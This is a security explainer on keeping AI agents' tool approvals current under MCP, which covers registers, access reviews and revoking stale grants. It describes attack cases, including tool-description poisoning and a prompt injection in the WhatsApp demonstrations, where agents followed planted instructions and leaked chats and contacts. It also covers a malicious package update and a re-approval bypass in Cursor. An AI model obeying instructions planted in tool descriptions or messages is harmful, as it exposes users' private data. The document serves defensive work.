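# Reviewing and revoking AI agents' access to tools as the tools and their surroundings change

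## What an agent is given when a tool is connected

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, with limited human involvement at each step. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that searches a mailbox or changes a booking. An agent's tools largely determine what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a Drive tool, or a browser or code tool with the credentials it needs.

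An organisation can write tools for its agent or connect the agent to services that other people run. Each such connection is a tool integration, though sellers may call it a plugin, connector, app or MCP server. Somebody approves it, usually once, and it stays in place until somebody removes it, even though the tool, its operator and the reason for the access can all change in the meantime. Keeping the approval accurate starts with knowing what access it gave the agent. The organisation can then record what the agent may do and who is responsible for it, review that record, notice changes, and revoke access that nobody can justify any more.

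Many integrations now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. The tools in use have also become more consequential. Stein collected 177,436 public MCP tools and used download counts to estimate which ones people use. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to tools that change something (editing a file, sending an e-mail, moving money) rose from 27% to 65%. These percentages are rough because the download counts cover only 3,854 servers and a download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool.

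An invented travel company will serve as the running example. Its support agent answers customers' questions about their bookings, and it has four integrations:

| Integration | What the agent uses it for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Reading customers' messages, writing replies and notes | Read and write |
| Customer database, run by an outside vendor | Looking up a customer's details and bookings | Read only |
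| E-mail sender, run by a third party | Sending confirmations | Send |
| In-house document search | Finding the company's own policies | Read only |

Each row is a grant, which covers everything one agent may do through one integration, including the tools it may use, the data it may reach and how long the permission lasts. The grant for the customer database deserves the most attention.

### From connection to first call

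Two programs matter most. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat product or a coding tool. The MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and in this case it belongs to the database vendor. Inside the host sits a small component called a client, one for each server, which carries the messages. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and for enforcing security policy. For the customer database, the connection goes like this:

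1. An administrator enters the address of the vendor's server in the host, and the host creates a client for it.
2. The client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server returns its tool definitions, which give the name, description and input format of each tool.
3. The administrator reads the definitions and approves the integration.
4. The client asks for customer data and the server refuses, because the request carries no credential. The refusal names the permission that the client needs, here `customers:read`. The host opens a browser window, the administrator logs in and agrees, and the client receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request.
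5. The host adds the definitions to the text that the model reads. When a customer writes in about a booking, the model picks the lookup tool and fills in the booking reference. The client sends this as a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code, and the host passes the result back to the model.

The permission named in step 4 is a scope. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses `files:read` and `files:write` as its examples. The login procedure is OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access an account. Cloudflare's *Authorization* explains that OAuth lets users grant limited access without sharing API keys or other credentials.

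Real connections often depart from this order. A server may require the token before it returns any list of tools, in which case the administrator agrees to a scope without having seen any tool definitions. Step 3 may not happen. Cloudflare's *McpClient* describes a toolkit in which all of a server's tools become available to the agent automatically when it connects, and the connection persists in storage. If an organisation using this toolkit wants somebody to read the definitions first, it has to add that step itself.

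The word "connected" can also mislead, because a tool can be connected without an open session. Under earlier versions of MCP, client and server opened a session with a handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the July 2026 version has no handshake or session, and each request stands alone. With this version, the database is "connected" because the host's settings have an entry for it and a token is stored. The integration stays live even if both go unused for a long time.

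### Definition, code and credential

The travel company administrator's single decision covered a description of the tool, the program behind it, and a permission to reach data. Each of these can change without the others.

The definition is the part that the administrator and the model can both read. On the day of approval, the vendor's server offers one tool:

```json
{
  "name": "lookup_customer",
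  "title": "Customer lookup",
  "description": "Finds one customer by booking reference. Returns contact details and current bookings.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_reference": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Six-character code from the confirmation e-mail"
      }
    },
    "required": ["booking_reference"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
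}
```

- `name` identifies the tool in a call. It has to be unique only within this server, so another integration could offer a tool with the same name.
- `title` is an optional label for people to read on a screen.
- `description` is free text. The model relies on it to decide when the tool fits the task.
- `inputSchema` sets out what a call must contain, here a single booking reference.
- `annotations` are optional hints about behaviour, in this case that the tool changes nothing.

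The vendor wrote all of this, including the hint that the tool is read-only. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations like this hint as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

When the model calls a tool, it runs code that it cannot inspect. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between a tool's description and its code with a weather tool. The description covers only weather queries, but the code also keeps a history of the cities people ask about, updates a user profile and sends a report to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm.

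To see how common such gaps are, Shi and colleagues ran an automated checker over 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code did. About a quarter of the cases involved effects the description left out, such as altering files or sending data elsewhere. The researchers checked 400 of the verdicts by hand and found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 misses among 200 that had passed. Because far more tools passed than failed, correcting for these errors raises the estimated share of faulty descriptions from 11% to roughly 13% of the tools that have one. Even a careful reading of a tool's definition therefore gives an administrator only weak evidence about its code.

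Where the code runs also matters. A local server is a package on the user's own machine, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that it runs under the user's identity and can reach the user's files. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, cites the protocol's own warning that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". A scope does very little to restrain such a program, which can read whatever the user can. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine and cannot reach the user's files, but its operator can replace the code at any time without the customer installing anything. MCP began with local programs, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) describes a shift towards remote ones. *Exposed by Design* reports that an internet scan had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP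 endpoints by May 2026. The travel company's database vendor runs a remote server.

The credential sets the outer limit on what the server should let the agent do, and its scopes are usually broader than any one tool. The company's token carries `customers:read`, which rules out changing a record but covers every customer in the database and any tool that only reads. Some integrations start with much broader access. According to the NSA, the user grants GitHub's MCP server blanket access, so its tools may be able to read and write in both private and public repositories.

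A scope also works only if the server checks it, and MCP makes authorization optional. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts Android, where the operating system enforces permissions at fixed points, with MCP, where each server defines its own checks. It reports that some servers have none and that many check once and keep the result. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) describes a demonstration he built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents. Three agents shared one server with eight tools. The sales agent could use four of them, and the finance and inventory agents two each. The limits held whatever the model tried, but when Gomez looked for the code that enforced them, he found that the server had no authentication. Only the host applied the restriction, so it did not limit anything else that could reach the server's address. An approval record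 that reads "two tools" may therefore describe only a setting in the host.

### Trust boundary, least privilege, access review

A trust boundary separates the components that an organisation controls or has vetted from those it neither controls nor has vetted. At the travel company, the document search sits inside the boundary, and the database vendor's server and the e-mail sender sit outside it. Data and instructions that cross the boundary need checking, including tool descriptions as well as query results. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* points out that when the host connects to a server, it gives the model the server's tool descriptions before the model calls anything. Text that an outsider wrote can therefore influence the agent even if the tool never runs. The agent also sends information out in the arguments of each call. Under the protocol's design principles, the host keeps the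 full conversation and sends each server only the context it needs.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two clear violations as examples: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings, and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. The principle applies to each integration and to the agent as a whole. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its loaded tools. The travel company's read-only database grant looks modest by itself, but the same agent can send e-mail, so someone who manipulated it could use both powers together.

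An access review, also called recertification, is a scheduled decision to keep, narrow or remove a grant. Companies have long done this for employees' accounts, but agents are harder to review because the organisation may not have a full list of them. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents that are running.

### Standing approval and the prompt before an action

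People use the word "approval" for two different decisions. In the NSA's GitHub example, a user consents to give the MCP server access to a GitHub account, and later clicks "allow" on a pop-up to let the agent take a particular action. The click covers only that action, but the consent is a standing approval that covers every later call, including calls nobody has thought of yet.

The MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require any particular way of asking. Hosts differ in how they ask, and users can often turn the prompts off. Stein mentions a mode of the coding agent Claude Code that skips them. A support agent that handles tickets all day could hardly wait for a person to approve every customer lookup. When the prompts are off, the standing approval is the only decision a person makes about the agent's tool calls.

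Prompts are still useful, because a person who sees the tool and its arguments can stop a wrong call. But a prompt will not show that the vendor has a new owner, or that the project behind the integration ended in the spring. Those facts affect whether the agent should have the tool at all, so an organisation has to record the standing approval, review it and, if necessary, revoke it.

### Day 47

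Forty-seven days after the travel company approved the customer database, the vendor updates its server. The server now lists a second tool, `export_customers`, and `lookup_customer` has a new description.

The travel company's host still has the same server address and the same token, with the same `customers:read` scope. The scope permits an export because an export only reads data. The vendor hasn't broken the protocol's rules either, since the specification allows a server's tools to change over time. If the host gives the agent every tool the server lists, the agent can call the export tool as soon as the host next fetches the list.

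The vendor may have tidied up some wording and added a feature that another client requested, or an intruder may have taken over the server. The tool list could look the same in both cases. The administrator approved one tool, which finds one customer at a time, and has not been asked about the export.

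## Why an approval given once goes out of date

When the travel company's administrator approved the customer database, the decision depended on facts that were true that day. The administrator knew what the tool did, who ran it, which scope the token carried and which other tools the agent had. The administrator also had a view, perhaps unwritten, of what data the scope gave access to, what the agent was for and who would answer for it. If one of these facts changes, the same administrator might decide differently, but the host keeps the connection open because it has no record of the reasons for the approval.

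An approval can therefore lapse in substance while it stays valid in form. For the customer database, the facts and some changes that could overtake them look like this:

| Part of the decision | On the day of approval | A later change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Finds one customer at a time | The vendor adds an export |
| Operator | A vendor that the company had checked | Another firm buys the vendor, or an intruder gets in |
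| Scopes | `customers:read` | Somebody adds write access to fix a complaint |
| Neighbouring tools | Ticket system, e-mail sender, document search | Somebody connects a web browser |
| Data | Contact details and bookings | The company starts to store passport numbers |
| Purpose | Answering questions about bookings | Marketing uses the agent to plan campaigns |
| Owner | The head of customer support | The head of customer support leaves |

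Many changes are harmless and don't need a new review, such as a vendor correcting a spelling mistake in a tool's description. A change is material if it could have altered the original decision to approve the tool. The export tool is a material change, because an administrator who agreed to one lookup at a time might well have refused it.

An organisation can reasonably accept routine updates unseen from a vendor that has a contract and a duty to announce changes, just as nobody re-approves a payroll service every time the supplier releases a new version. But accepting whatever the vendor does next is a much bigger decision than accepting one lookup tool, and somebody should make it knowingly. Unseen updates are also riskier for agents than for payroll staff, because a clerk who finds a new "export everything" button will probably wonder about it, whereas an agent may simply use it. And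 trust in the vendor doesn't cover changes inside the travel company, such as a new neighbouring tool, a new purpose or a departed owner.

### The tool changes

The NSA's May 2026 guidance describes the Day 47 problem almost exactly in a passage on poor approval workflows. Once a host trusts a server, the server's operator can often change what it does or which data it reaches without anyone's approval. Users often do not hear of the change, whether it is malicious or well meant. A service that was harmless when approved may, after a series of small improvements, reach sensitive resources without triggering a review. The NSA traces part of the problem to MCP, whose documentation states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. Enforcement is therefore up to the people who build hosts and servers, and some of their products have no way to record an approval.

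A developer published a package named `postmark-mcp` on npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers install code. It let agents send e-mail through Postmark, a company that sends e-mail for other businesses' software, and it worked. In a September 2025 attack, version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled. Koi, a security company whose scanner flagged the new version, found no other changes. Each message was still sent successfully, so neither the agents nor their users had any reason to suspect a fault.

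The fifteen good versions that, in Koi's account, built up trust before the developer betrayed it cover only about two days. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September. A copy of ReversingLabs' page on version 1.0.9, stored on 29 September, gives that version's age as 14 days, which fits the upload date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates the publication of Koi's findings to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release.

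The scale is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 e-mails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of them were in active use. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total. Neither figure is a count of confirmed victims.

The package was also a bad choice from the start. Postmark said that it had never published its MCP server on npm and had no involvement with this one; the developer had copied the code from Postmark's public project and reused the name. Checking Postmark's list of official tools before installing would have shown that the package was not on it. For a company that had already installed the package, re-reading the tool's definition would not have revealed the theft, because it was in the code. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already on people's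 machines kept working.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, had a different weakness. A project's settings file can list MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and ignored its contents. Somebody with permission to edit the shared file could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless command, then replace it with a harmful one. Cursor would run the new command without a prompt whenever the colleague opened the project. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, used this to take control of a test machine.

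The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor's developers fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. No real attacks using it are known. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10 and includes a note dated 4 August from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation. Tenable, another security company, also reports no exploitation before the researchers told Cursor.

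When Cursor asked for approval, the user read a command and agreed to it, but the software then applied that agreement to a command the user had never seen. Since the fix, any edit to an entry, even one extra space, brings up a new prompt. That prevents this problem, but people who see many prompts about spaces may stop reading them.

### The grant grows

A grant expands when somebody adds a scope, but it can also expand while its list of scopes stays the same. The operator may add a tool that an existing scope already covers, as the database vendor did with its export, or the data behind a scope may grow richer while the tool stays the same.

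Suppose a manager at the travel company gets tired of correcting misspelt names and asks for the support agent to have write access to customer records. Two months later, the vendor merges loyalty accounts into the database. In the autumn, staff start typing passport numbers into the notes field because an airline wants them. Each step makes sense to the person who takes it. By the end of the year, the agent can alter records and read passport numbers, although nobody at the company approved that combination.

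The NSA gives a similar example, in which a developer sets up a server that provides weather information for a location and adds no restrictions because weather data is harmless. Somebody later repurposes the server to handle sensitive data about the people or equipment at that location. The original decision was sensible for weather data, but the server remains unrestricted because nobody reconsidered that decision when its use changed.

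There seems to be no well-documented incident in which an agent's access grew step by step until somebody abused it. The official examples are invented, and the argument rests largely on reasoning and on a comparison with long-serving employees, who are known to accumulate permissions. This support is weaker than the support for the risk of malicious updates. A slow expansion would also be hard to spot in an incident report, which normally records what access the intruder had but seldom how it became so wide.

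Software can make the problem worse by reusing old permission decisions. In their April 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn about systems that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and then keep using the result. An attacker can exploit what the agencies call a stale "allow" decision to take actions the system should by then refuse.

Their example closely resembles the travel company's. An organisation has an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component, reviews its privileges only superficially and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent is still working from cached permissions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check on every request. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker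 reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

If the system checks permissions at every call, any change to them takes effect at the next call. When the travel company removes the agent's write access on Monday, the agent loses it on Monday, whereas a cached permission might last until the next restart. But the check only compares each request with the permissions on file. If the file still allows write access that nobody needs any more, the system will keep allowing it, thousands of times a day. Checking at every call therefore fixes outdated cached permissions, but the organisation has to correct outdated approvals separately.

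### The surroundings change

A tool can become dangerous even if nobody has changed it. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) demonstrates this with an agent that has a trusted connection to WhatsApp. The researchers then connected the agent to a second server, which they controlled. It offered one tool, a "fact of the day", and the description the user approved was harmless.

From its second launch onwards, the server gave a different description of its fact-of-the-day tool. The new description contained instructions for using the agent's WhatsApp tools, and the agent followed them and sent the user's chat history to a number the researchers had chosen. The agent didn't have to call the fact-of-the-day tool for this to happen, because the model reads all the descriptions it receives. Sandboxing the new server would not have prevented this, because its code did nothing harmful.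 The host asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but only a short greeting was visible in the confirmation window.

In this experiment, the agent was given another tool, and that tool's definition changed after it was approved. The WhatsApp connection did not change, so a reviewer who examined only that grant would have found the right server, tools and permissions.

Two days later the researchers added an experiment with no malicious server. They sent the user an ordinary WhatsApp message containing instructions, and when the agent read it, the agent leaked the user's contacts. The attack took more adjustment to get working, and the researchers thought this might be because models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. The attack needed only a tool that reads what strangers write and a tool that can send messages.

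The travel company's agent takes in text from anyone who writes to customer support, through the ticket system, and can send text to anyone, through the e-mail sender. If the company connected the database first and the e-mail sender a month later, it approved database access when the agent could look customers up but had no easy way to send their details elsewhere. Adding the e-mail sender made the database access riskier than it was when the company approved it. An administrator looking only at the e-mail sender would have missed this, because it would have looked like a tool for sending confirmations.

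The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Four tools make six pairs, a fifth adds four more, and ten tools make 45. Nobody will study all 45 pairs, and most don't matter, but approving a fifth tool means reviewing the other four again with it in mind.

An agent's surroundings also include other agents. In another invented case from ASD's ACSC, an organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and it checks those permissions just once, when the agent goes live. Other agents gradually begin to depend on what the procurement agent produces and stop questioning what it does. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments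 without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

The access in this story was too wide from the start, and an attentive reviewer could have caught that on the first day. But the other agents' reliance built up afterwards, without a new scope or a new tool, and made the same permissions far more dangerous. The tool was also low-risk by itself, so an organisation that reviews tools according to what each can do alone would look at it last.

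### The people change

Suppose the travel company's head of customer support leaves. The agent keeps answering tickets, so there is no fault to investigate, and after a while nobody can say whether it still needs the e-mail sender. An approval can also go out of date after a successful pilot. Suppose the company approved the agent's access to the database for a trial in which two employees read every reply before it went out. Once the agent sends replies by itself, the safeguard that justified the approval is gone, even though the database integration's settings haven't changed.

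There seems to be no published incident in which an owner's departure led to the misuse of an agent's tools. The documented cases occurred at the other end of the connection, where somebody new obtained a credential that a customer had issued to an operator.

The largest of them involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift reach customers' accounts in other services, especially Salesforce, where businesses keep sales records and support cases. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that thieves used those tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large amounts of Salesforce data, which they then searched for passwords and access keys. Companies that had let the chat agent read their support cases had in effect also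 let it read whatever people had typed into them. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The customers' settings showed the same app, scopes and tokens as before. Only the people using the tokens had changed. SecurityWeek reported that an investigation by the security firm Mandiant had traced the intrusion back months earlier, when the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025.

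Customers learned of the thefts in stages. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but the notice did not mention that anybody had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce that day. The public warning about the thefts came on 26 August, when Salesloft was still indicating that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail integration to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts on 9 August. The researchers now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

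Many victims of these thefts presumably still wanted Drift, so the thefts do not show that the approvals were out of date. But a token that nobody needs is as useful to a thief as one in daily use. Secureworks, a security company owned by Sophos, shut down its Drift instance and all associated integrations in April 2025, according to Sophos (2025). That should have left nothing for the thieves to use in August. Sophos itself still had Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

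Salesloft's security changed again during the clean-up. While Drift was offline, the company replaced credentials, improved its logging, strengthened logins for privileged users and cut privileges. A customer that reconnected afterwards would be using a service that was probably safer than the one it had first approved, but the old approval would not have covered these changes either.

In the second case, the company had not approved the connection in any organised way. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed in April 2026 that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems. The attack began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that one Vercel employee used. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company released a consumer office suite in June 2025 with a feature that let AI agents act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel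 employee signed up with a work account and granted the "Allow All" permission. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but its Google settings apparently let a single employee give an outside tool broad access.

Trend Micro dates the first infection at Context.ai to about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, hired investigators, told one customer and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The attacker used one of these tokens to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel, moved from there into the employee's Vercel account, and read customers' stored settings, some of which held passwords and keys. Vercel first identified a limited number of affected customers and later found a few more. It closed the incident on 16 October.

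By the time of Vercel's disclosure, the product that the employee had signed up for no longer existed. Context.ai's statement doesn't say when the attacker used the token, so it is unclear whether the permission was still active after the product shut down. Vercel evidently thought that this could have happened elsewhere, because on 19 April, about a month after the shutdown, it urged administrators at other organisations to check their Google accounts for the Context.ai app immediately. An administrator with a list of grants and the reasons for them could have revoked the app's access in March, but there may have been no such list for a connection that one employee had made alone.

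### Attacks, demonstrations and stolen tokens

These cases support different conclusions, but people who argue for stricter reviews sometimes treat them as equivalent. Some also took much longer to discover than others.

| Case | Type of evidence | How long it went unseen | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | Malicious update, real attack | 8 days from release to Koi's report | Koi's package scanner |
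| Cursor | Flaw that researchers demonstrated | Unknown before the report; fixed 13 days after it | Check Point's researchers |
| WhatsApp | Demonstration | Does not apply | Invariant Labs staged it |
| Drift | Stolen tokens, real attack | 12 days from first known use to revocation | Salesloft detected a problem; Google's researchers described the thefts |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Stolen token, real attack | About a month from the discovery of the intrusion to the discovery of the token theft | Context.ai, with information from Vercel |

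Accounts differ on whether attackers have already rewritten the definition of a remote tool after users approved it. Security writers call such a malicious change a rug pull. The NSA includes the WhatsApp case among its examples of real-world security issues, but researchers ran that attack on an agent they had set up themselves. `postmark-mcp` did steal from real users, but it was a package that people installed on their own machines, and the change was in its code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also records it as a package that turned malicious in version 1.0.16. The thieves in the Drift and Vercel cases used tokens and did not need any tool to change.

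Real attackers have altered the code of an approved tool and used standing permissions that customers gave to somebody else. Researchers have shown that silently redefining a remote tool works, but none of these five cases documents criminals doing it. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Invariant Labs points out, a server can switch to its harmful description briefly or only for selected users, which makes the attack hard to trace. A victim who kept no copy of the earlier description would have little to show an investigator.

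### How fast approvals go stale

There seems to be no adequate study of how often tools change after approval. Shi and colleagues compared tools' descriptions with their code but did not follow the tools over time. Stein's figures show which kinds of tools people use over time, but little about how any one tool changes. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, so some tools may hardly change at all, which is a problem if nobody fixes their flaws.

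A useful study would pick a fixed sample of servers that organisations use, store their tool definitions every day for a year, log each new release, and have people judge which changes were material. It would still miss changes to the code on remote servers, which outsiders cannot see. It would also miss changes to scopes, neighbouring tools, purposes and owners, which only the organisation can count because they happen inside it.

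A simple model can at least give a feel for the sizes involved. Its inputs are invented, and the results are illustrative. Suppose that changes to an integration arrive independently of one another and at a constant total rate of r a year, counting every part of the decision. Divide a period of t years into n short slices. The chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of none in the whole period is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

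exp(−rt)

which is the chance that the approval still describes reality after time t.

Suppose six changes a year affect the travel company's database integration: three to the tool and one each to its scopes, its neighbours and its people. After a quarter of a year, rt is 1.5, and the chance that nothing has changed is 22%. Most of those changes will be trivial. If each independently has a one in ten chance of being material, material changes occur at a rate of 0.6 a year and the same formula applies. The last column is for a hypothetical larger organisation with 40 such integrations.

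| Time since approval | Chance of no change at all (r = 6) | Chance of no material change (r = 0.6) | Of 40 integrations, expected number materially out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 days | 46% | 93% | 3 |
| A quarter | 22% | 86% | 5 or 6 |
| Half a year | 5% | 74% | 10 |
| A year | Under 1% | 55% | 18 |

If somebody brings all 40 approvals up to date at the end of each quarter, another five or six will lapse during the next one. If nobody does, nearly half will have lapsed after a year. The travel company has only four integrations, but on these numbers the chance that at least one of them has changed materially by day 47 is 27%. How often to hold reviews also depends on how much damage follows between one review and the next, which these figures don't measure.

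The result depends heavily on the guess that one change in ten is material. If only one in a hundred were, an approval would have a 94% chance of lasting the year, and the objection that people should simply trust their vendors would look much stronger. If one in three were, the chance would be about 14%. An organisation can improve the guess by logging changes and noting which would have led someone to reconsider the approval.

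The changes that make approvals go out of date are not independent of one another. A single release can change a tool's description, its code and the scopes it asks for. A reorganisation can remove the owners of a dozen grants in a week, and a break-in at one operator can affect all its customers, as with Drift. If each integration's chance of lapsing stays the same, these links don't change the average of five or six in a quarter, but they make it a poor forecast of any particular quarter. One quarter may bring no material changes and the next fifteen, and a team with just enough staff for the average would fall behind in the second.

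The rate also varies between products, since a new one may change every week and an abandoned one may never change. If half of the 40 integrations had 1.2 material changes a year and the other half had none, the average rate would still be 0.6. But after a year 65% of the approvals would still be sound instead of 55%, and every lapsed one would be in the first half. Giving all 40 the same attention would then waste half the effort.

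The model simplifies the effects of changes in two more ways. It treats each change as material or trivial on its own, although two trivial changes can be material together. For example, one tool might start to return e-mail addresses while a neighbouring tool gains the ability to send attachments. The model also treats every lapse as permanent, although a vendor may withdraw its new export tool a week later.

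The model fits attackers worst, because they choose when to act. Invariant Labs' server changed its description only after the user had approved it, at the next launch, whereas in the model the day after an approval is no riskier than any other day.

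## Recording each integration, its owner and the reason for its access

To tell whether an approval is out of date, a reviewer must compare the current integration with what the administrator approved and why. The travel company's host doesn't record the reasons, so the company needs a register with one record for each grant. The work begins with a search for existing integrations, because administrators filling in the register from memory would leave out any that nobody told them about, such as the office suite that one Vercel employee connected alone.

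### Finding what nobody registered

An ordinary inventory of installed software is a poor guide. Speakeasy, a vendor of MCP tools, points out that an MCP server can be a few lines in a settings file or just a remote address. A software scan picks up the code editor but not the servers that the editor connects to. The organisation has to look in several places, because each has gaps:

| Where to look | What turns up | What stays hidden |
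|---|---|---|
| Host settings, on laptops and in shared code projects | Local and remote servers that somebody has configured | Anything on machines the organisation doesn't manage |
| Lists of connected apps and keys at each provider | OAuth grants, API keys and service accounts | Servers that need no credential there, and often which agent uses a key |
| Scans of the internal network | Servers that listen on a network port | Local servers without a port, and servers run by outsiders |
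| Logs of outgoing traffic | Calls to remote servers | Local servers that never call out |

Host settings are a good place to start because they contain each server's address or the command that launches it. Some settings files are stored in shared projects, as in the Cursor case, so someone has to search code repositories as well as laptops.

Local servers start and stop on machines that the company may not control. CloudEagle's *Why MCP Servers Are Becoming Your Next Ungoverned Access Surface* calls trying to list them all a losing game and recommends looking for their credentials instead. A server that reads company data needs a key or an account in a system that the company controls. The travel company can ask whoever runs the ticket system, the database and the e-mail service to list every app and key with access.

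That request has to cover more than OAuth. *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026), the state of Maryland's rules for its staff, cites an analysis of 5,200 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. An administrator who checks only the connected-apps screen would miss the keys.

The NSA recommends regular network scans for MCP servers that have no login, run outdated versions or were installed without approval. At the travel company, a scan could find the in-house document search but not the database vendor's server or the e-mail sender, which run elsewhere. It would also miss most local servers. Obsidian Security's *MCP Server Inventory* (2026) explains that another program launches these as subprocesses, with no port or hostname. It also asserts that local servers are the majority, though that claim deserves some caution because Obsidian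 sells security products.

Microsoft describes governing its own MCP servers by combining signals from laptops, code repositories, coding tools, its gateway and its low-code platforms into one catalogue, though it presents much of this as a goal. When the finished system finds an unknown server on a laptop, it should draft a registration, message the likely owner and block direct calls until somebody has vetted the server. If Microsoft is still working towards this, a smaller company should expect its first list to be incomplete.

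Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many integrations remain undiscovered. Suppose a larger organisation finds 30 integrations in host settings and 24 in providers' lists, with 18 appearing in both. The settings search found 18 of the 24 in the providers' lists, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all integrations, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. The two searches together found 36, which leaves about four undiscovered. This estimate assumes that an integration missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. In practice, both searches may miss an integration that runs on a personal laptop with a personal key, so the true number is probably higher.

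### Comparing the register with what is live

Suppose the travel company's first search finds six connections, but the register lists four. A team leader connected a calendar for a trial and forgot about it. The ticket system also has an API key named "pilot" that nobody has used since January. The document search is in the register but now runs at a different address.

The calendar needs a recorded owner and a reason for its access, and the company can block it until it has both. The company can revoke the old key at once if nobody claims it. The new address may only mean that the IT team moved a server, but somebody has to confirm that before correcting the record. If the administrator overwrites the register with whatever the search finds, the register will always match the live systems, and comparing them will never reveal an unapproved change.

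If a record has no live connection, somebody may have removed the integration without telling anyone, or the search may be unable to detect it. Microsoft's catalogue keeps a last-seen date for each server and retires stale entries. Before retiring an entry, the company should check with the provider that the credential no longer works, because a token can keep working after its server disappears.

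The NSA also advises comparing successive scans, since MCP servers may change ports. The comparison shows what has changed since the last scan. It won't reveal an unapproved server that was already running at the first scan, so the company also needs to compare each scan with the register.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from the registry, and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. With both controls in place, an unregistered integration is blocked by default, so anyone who wants to use it has a reason to register it.

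Switching this on before the first search is complete would break integrations that people depend on, and could lead teams to hide others. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* warns that disabling every agent account can push teams towards less transparent kinds of account. Maryland prohibits unregistered servers, whereas Microsoft's internal programme sends a friendly reminder to staff who connect to one, with a way to register it. A company that doesn't know how many forgotten connections it has will probably find more of them by offering an amnesty with a deadline, after which it can deny any that remain.

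### The fields of a record

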